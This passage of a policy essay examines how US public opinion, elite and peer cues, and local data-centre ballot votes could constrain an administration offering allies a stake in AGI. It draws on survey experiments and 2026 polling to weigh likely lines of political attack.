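Even people who dislike global inequality would have little reason to support payments to most allies. Japan, Germany and Australia are rich, so giving them part of the profits could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. The equity in Forethought's plan would do more for poorer countries, but many of them have no defence treaty with the United States. In the Reagan Institute's June survey, only 33 percent wanted foreign aid to be a major focus of American foreign policy.

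American workers would have a competing claim on the money. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 70 percent of Americans said AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent a year earlier.

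## How far public opinion binds an administration

Public opinion can constrain a president in several ways. Voters can punish the president's party at the next election. Members of Congress who fear for their seats can withhold money, hold hearings or refuse to ratify a treaty. Falling approval can make the president's other policies harder to pass. Officials may drop an idea before announcing it because they expect opponents to attack it.

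How much resistance an offer to share AGI with allies would meet in Congress depends on the form of the offer. The Commerce Department already selects packages of AI exports for federal support, so an administration could sell allies access without asking Congress for much. A treaty that gave allies votes would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A Republican president would also face a hostile House, because Democrats take control of it in January 2027.

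### What people vote on

An unpopular policy does a president little electoral harm if few people think about it when they vote. In the Chicago Council's July 2026 survey, Smeltz and colleagues found that 37 percent of Americans named inflation and the cost of living as most important to their vote. Government corruption and control of Congress came next, at 19 percent each. Only 2 percent named the war with Iran, and even fewer would probably vote mainly on an agreement about AI.

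But the 2 percent understates the war's political importance. In Council polling, 86 percent said the war was bad for the cost of living, so someone angry about fuel prices could have named inflation while blaming the war for it. *US Foreign Policy Leaders Say America Should Take an Active Role* (Busby, Tama and Monten 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for the midterm result. Vance may be wrong about what moved voters, but an administration whose vice president believes that a foreign policy lost it an election will probably be more careful in later foreign policy decisions.

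Measured salience also changes when people can call more than one issue important. In *Affordability vs. Accountability*, Smeltz and Dong (2026) asked Americans in late November about priorities for the new Congress. Sixty-nine percent called reducing the cost of living very important, compared with 58 percent for ending the war in Iran, 53 percent for improving relations with allies and 46 percent for regulating AI. A member of Congress could cite these figures as a reason to take up an AGI agreement. But they are weak evidence that voters would reward anyone for doing so, since respondents could call an issue very important without giving anything up for it.

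### When voters follow their leaders

If voters take their views from politicians, a president may be able to create the support an offer needs. The political scientist John Zaller set out the best-known version of this theory in 1992, and Adam Berinsky extended it to wartime opinion in 2009. In Guisinger and Saunders's summary (*Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, 2016), agreement between the parties' leaders raises support for the government's policy among well-informed people, while disagreement divides the public by political outlook.

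Berinsky tested the theory in June 2006 with a hypothetical American intervention in South Korea. Party cues affected support, while information about casualties had no statistically significant effect. Among Democrats, Republican endorsements lowered support, but Democratic endorsements did not raise it.

Guisinger and Saunders wanted to know why cues work on some issues and fail on others. They ran nine experiments in a 2012 survey, most with about 2,000 people, and analysed the responses of those who identified with or leaned towards a party. On each issue, a control group read a short description. Three other groups also read the same expert opinion, attributed to either experts in general, Democratic experts or Republican experts. The table shows how much each attribution changed agreement with the experts on four of the issues. An asterisk marks a change statistically significant at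 the 10 percent level.

| Expert view | Party | Agreed without a message (%) | Experts in general (points) | Democratic experts (points) | Republican experts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not retaliate against China over its currency | Democrats | 13 | +23* | +16* | +12* |
| | Republicans | 8 | +16* | +18* | +20* |
| Make more use of the World Trade Organization to settle disputes | Democrats | 19 | +16* | +20* | +4 |
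| | Republicans | 13 | +23* | +23* | +34* |
| Let rulings of an international investment tribunal bind Americans | Democrats | 43 | +11 | +6 | −4 |
| | Republicans | 17 | +4 | +1 | +8 |
| Adopt a cap-and-trade system for greenhouse gases | Democrats | 58 | +1 | 0 | −11* |
| | Republicans | 18 | 0 | 0 | +11* |

Few people in either party agreed with the experts on China's currency or the World Trade Organization at first, and almost any messenger could change their minds. The parties already disagreed strongly about cap and trade, and only the Republican message changed opinions on it. That message won over some Republicans but put off as many Democrats, who had been the policy's main supporters.

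Of these issues, the tribunal is the closest to giving allies a say in the rules, because it also involves accepting outside decisions. None of the messages significantly raised agreement in either party, though the general message reduced outright opposition among Democrats by 11 points. Only about half the sample answered this question, with roughly 93 Republicans in each group. The eight-point rise in agreement among Republicans after the Republican message is well within the margin of error of about 12 points, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect.

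Guisinger and Saunders also asked about ratifying the International Criminal Court treaty, and messages raised agreement with the experts by as much as 27 points. But their tables show only 8 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans in favour of ratification before any message. Those figures reverse the usual partisan pattern and are far below the large majorities who supported taking part in the court in Chicago Council surveys in the early 2000s. The tables may have the expert view labelled the wrong way round, so the question about the tribunal is a safer guide.

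Opinion on AGI could resemble opinion on either the currency question or cap and trade, depending on what an administration offered. The partisan gap on shared AI safety standards was only six points in June 2026, and many people have no firm view of AI policy, so experts might persuade voters in both parties to accept common standards. The gap on compromise with allies was 41 points, about as wide as on cap and trade. Opinion on giving allies a say in the rules or a veto would probably start closer to opinion on cap and trade, where a president's endorsement can lose as many voters as it gains.

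These experiments probably exaggerate what a real campaign could achieve, because participants read one message, heard no reply and answered at once. In August and September 2013, when the United States seemed close to launching airstrikes on Syria, Guisinger and Saunders repeated their question about intervening there. This time the messages had almost no effect. Guisinger and Saunders suggest that weariness after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had made people hard to persuade.

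The choice of messenger may also matter within a party. *Armies and Influence* (Jost 2023) reports two experiments on how people respond when politicians from their own party disagree. People deferred more to politicians with greater experience, especially in a trusted institution. Jost argues that this holds even when the institution's expertise has little to do with the issue. A retired general might therefore be a better advocate for an AGI partnership than an AI executive, despite knowing less about the technology.

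### Values and peers

In July 2014, during a war between Israel and Hamas, politicians in both parties firmly backed Israel, and the Senate unanimously blamed Hamas. Gallup nevertheless found that 65 percent of Republicans and 31 percent of Democrats thought Israel's actions were justified, a gap that would be unlikely if people simply followed their leaders. Kertzer and Zeitzoff (2017) use this case in *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* to argue that people have principles even if they lack information, and that they also learn from one another.

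The Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues* describes five experiments with about 4,500 American adults between 2014 and 2016. Participants read an invented news article about a foreign policy proposal, such as a larger military presence in Asia. The researchers randomly varied whether politicians from each party supported the proposal and whether other survey participants did. They also measured each person's general attitudes towards military force and American leadership.

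In Kertzer and Zeitzoff's experiments, participants consistently became more supportive of a proposal when they learned that their peers supported it, and less supportive when they learned that their peers opposed it. The effects of politicians' views varied a great deal between issues. Peers' views influenced participants at least as much as politicians' views did, but participants' existing attitudes mattered much more than either.

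Party elites in Washington had less influence on Trump voters and on people with little trust in government, but Trump himself may still influence them. Many of his voters in 2016 were rejecting the party's established leaders, and any Republican offer to share AGI with allies now would come from him or need his approval.

If Kertzer and Zeitzoff are right, early polls on AGI could affect opinion as well as measure it. Reading that most Americans oppose giving allies a vote might persuade some undecided people to oppose it too. Since question wording can easily produce a majority on either side, both the administration and its opponents would have reason to publish a favourable poll first.

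### Whether politicians respond to opinion

Polls and votes can show that opinion and policy move together, but they can't easily show which causes which. To address this problem, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, ran a survey experiment on current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. The study's *Supplementary Information* reports that they found contact details for 288 people, of whom 87 answered.

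Each member read about armed attackers who had entered northern Israel through a tunnel and escaped back into Lebanon. The security establishment disagreed about whether to strike the attackers' bases. Half the members read that more than 75 percent of voters favoured a strike, and the other half read that more than 75 percent opposed it. In both versions, citizens were demonstrating and writing to their representatives. Members then said whether they would support the strike.

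Members were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. They also expected a government that defied the public over a war to suffer serious political damage. The questionnaire listed four possible consequences: losing support in the polls, finding it harder to win backing for other policies, losing seats and falling from power.

The experiment had only 87 participants, so it can't measure the effect precisely. The difference between the two groups would have to be about 21 points to exceed the margin of error. About three-quarters of the participants had left the Knesset and no longer had to worry about re-election, so their answers may understate how strongly serving politicians respond. But former members may also find it easy to defer to voters in a hypothetical crisis, with no party leader giving instructions.

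The scenario gave politicians strong reasons to pay attention: a lopsided majority, heavy media coverage and crowds in the streets. An administration that announced an AGI agreement would be unlikely to face anything similar. The study is good evidence that politicians respond to public opinion that strong and visible, but much weaker evidence that they would respond to a 55–45 split in a poll on a subject few people follow.

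Tomz and colleagues also tested whether voters choose leaders for their security policies. In Israel, participants compared four pairs of invented parties that differed in their economic, security and religious policies and in their leaders' gender and experience. Americans evaluated invented candidates in two surveys in 2017. In both countries, security policy influenced choices as much as economic and religious policy did, and far more than gender, race or experience.

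That result seems to conflict with the 2 percent who named the Iran war as their main voting issue. But participants in the experiment saw each candidate's security policy in a table with everything else about the candidate, while real voters may never learn a candidate's position. Both results make sense if voters care about security policy once somebody draws their attention to it. For AGI, an opponent would probably be the one to do that.

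### What leaders think, and what they think voters think

The University of Texas at Austin and the Chicago Council surveyed 449 foreign policy leaders from government, Congress, think tanks, interest groups, the media and universities, and published the results in November 2026. Busby and colleagues report that 93 percent of the leaders, including 83 percent of Republicans and 98 percent of Democrats, wanted the United States to take an active part in the world. Leaders in both parties also strongly agreed on supporting NATO and using force to defend European allies.

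Republican leaders and Republican voters held similar views on the administration's most disputed policies. Fifty-eight percent of the leaders thought going to war with Iran was the right decision, and 63 percent of Republicans in the public said in July that the war was worth fighting. Fifty-three percent of the leaders said tariffs were good for the economy, as did 56 percent of Republicans in the public. This similarity doesn't show who influenced whom, and both groups could have been following the president.

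Foreign policy experts in both parties largely agreed about NATO, but among the public, Democrats were 31 percentage points more likely than Republicans to support the American commitment to it. If Republican voters followed their party's experts, the gap should be much smaller. Many are presumably listening to Trump or relying on their own views about what allies owe. Republican voters therefore might not support an AGI partnership even if Republican experts did.

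Leaders may also misjudge what the public will accept. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,852 members of the foreign policy elite with 13,687 members of the public, using seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024. Across 24 questions, the elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. The main cause was a stereotype of the public, and elites who held it most strongly made the largest errors. In an accompanying experiment, elites underestimated how much the public responds to signals from international organisations.

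An administration could therefore abandon an AGI offer that voters would have tolerated. The mistake would go unnoticed, because an offer that officials drop in private leads to no vote and no fall in approval. Officials could also make the opposite mistake. The 24 questions concerned foreign policy, and officials who know the public is fairly friendly to allies could still underestimate how much it worries about AI.

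### NATO under a president who attacks it

Despite Trump's long campaign against NATO, most Americans, including a smaller majority of Republicans, still want to keep or increase the American commitment.

Zaller's version of the theory that the public follows its leaders can account for much of this apparent exception. Leaders have not united against NATO. Democratic politicians and most Republican foreign policy experts defend it, so Republican voters have heard conflicting views from their own side. Some Democrats may also have become more supportive because Trump was not, just as Democrats turned against cap and trade when Republican experts endorsed it.

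Republicans sometimes reject Trump's position outright. Smeltz reports that in late 2026 majorities in both parties opposed lifting sanctions on Russia under Trump's deal on Russian diesel. Americans had spent years hearing that Russia was an adversary, which presumably made them harder to persuade. They have no comparable experience with the question of sharing AGI, so a president's opinion might influence them more.

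Public support for NATO has constrained Trump less than the polls might suggest, because a president can weaken an agreement a good deal without formally ending it. A 2023 law bars a president from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Despite the law and the polls, Trump has threatened to leave, demanded Greenland from Denmark and cast doubt on the promise to defend allies.

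NATO also already exists, so an administration that wants to leave has to overcome a law, a treaty and more than 75 years of habit. Supporters of an agreement on AGI would have to persuade others to create one, and voters who didn't care either way wouldn't help them.

### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026 many Americans voted on local measures to restrict the construction of data centres, a part of the AI industry. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, published by Political Wire, reports that CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states and that voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

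In the AI Policy Institute's national poll in June, by contrast, more voters would allow new data centres in their own communities, with safeguards, than would ban them. The votes don't prove the poll wrong, because measures get onto ballots in places where opponents have already organised, so the 41 communities were probably more hostile than the country as a whole. A ballot measure also may not offer the safeguards the poll described, and people who dislike a project have more reason to turn out than people who are content with it.

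The results show how opinion can bind even when the national majority is permissive. Residents could object to a specific building and a possible rise in their bills, and the ballot let them act without waiting for a politician to take up their cause. They didn't need a view about AI itself, and some who voted against a data centre probably use a chatbot every day.

An AGI offer to allies would at first have none of these features. No state or town would vote on it, and its costs would be uncertain and spread across the country. When announced, it would look much more like a decision about NATO, which most people hear about from politicians and few base their votes on.

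Public opinion could constrain an administration more once construction began. Under Forethought's plan, half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and each would need a site, a power supply and often local permission. Residents who couldn't vote down the agreement could still delay the data centres it depended on. An administration could build on federal land, but it would then have to defend overriding local people for a project partly owned by foreign governments.

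### How an opponent could make voters care

Electricity bills are the most obvious line of attack, because they connect a remote agreement to the cost of living. Even selling access would be open to this attack, though it might seem the safest form of stake because allies would pay for it. If Japanese firms ran American models in American data centres, an opponent could say that families in Virginia were paying more for power so that companies in Osaka could use it. The claim could be effective even if it were wrong about why bills had risen.

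Opinion on tariffs suggests that a president could keep many supporters despite a policy that they think raises the cost of living. In the Chicago Council's 2026 polls, 81 percent of Americans, including 62 percent of Republicans, said tariffs had been bad for the cost of living, but 64 percent of Republicans said they were good for creating jobs. People may accept higher prices when a leader they trust gives them another reason to support the policy. Independents would be harder to reassure, as 86 percent blamed tariffs for raising the cost of living.

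If allies received a share of the gains from AI, jobs would give opponents a better line of attack. Most Americans expect AI to reduce employment, and an opponent could contrast laid-off workers with foreign governments collecting dividends. An administration could respond by paying Americans a dividend first, but that would leave less for the allies or make the project more expensive.

A veto or an allied kill switch would invite an argument about loss of control. Half of Americans told the Chicago Council in 2026 that AI is a critical threat to the country's vital interests, El Baz and Bach report. Some would worry about foreign leaders controlling American technology, and others about nobody controlling it. An administration could tell the second group that an allied switch adds a safeguard. An opponent would do better to focus on foreign control, because people would understand "Berlin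 can turn it off" without further explanation.

Opponents of the offer would also gain by making it a party issue early. Guisinger and Saunders conclude that people who want to stop an expert view from spreading should polarise it, because neutral experts then lose their influence. This makes publicity risky for the administration. Explaining the agreement to voters while they have no fixed opinion could win their support, but it would also alert the other party to something it could attack.

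Building more of the data centres in allied countries would reduce complaints about electricity and water. But it would strengthen the other two criticisms of an administration by sending construction jobs abroad and putting expensive American chips under foreign jurisdiction.
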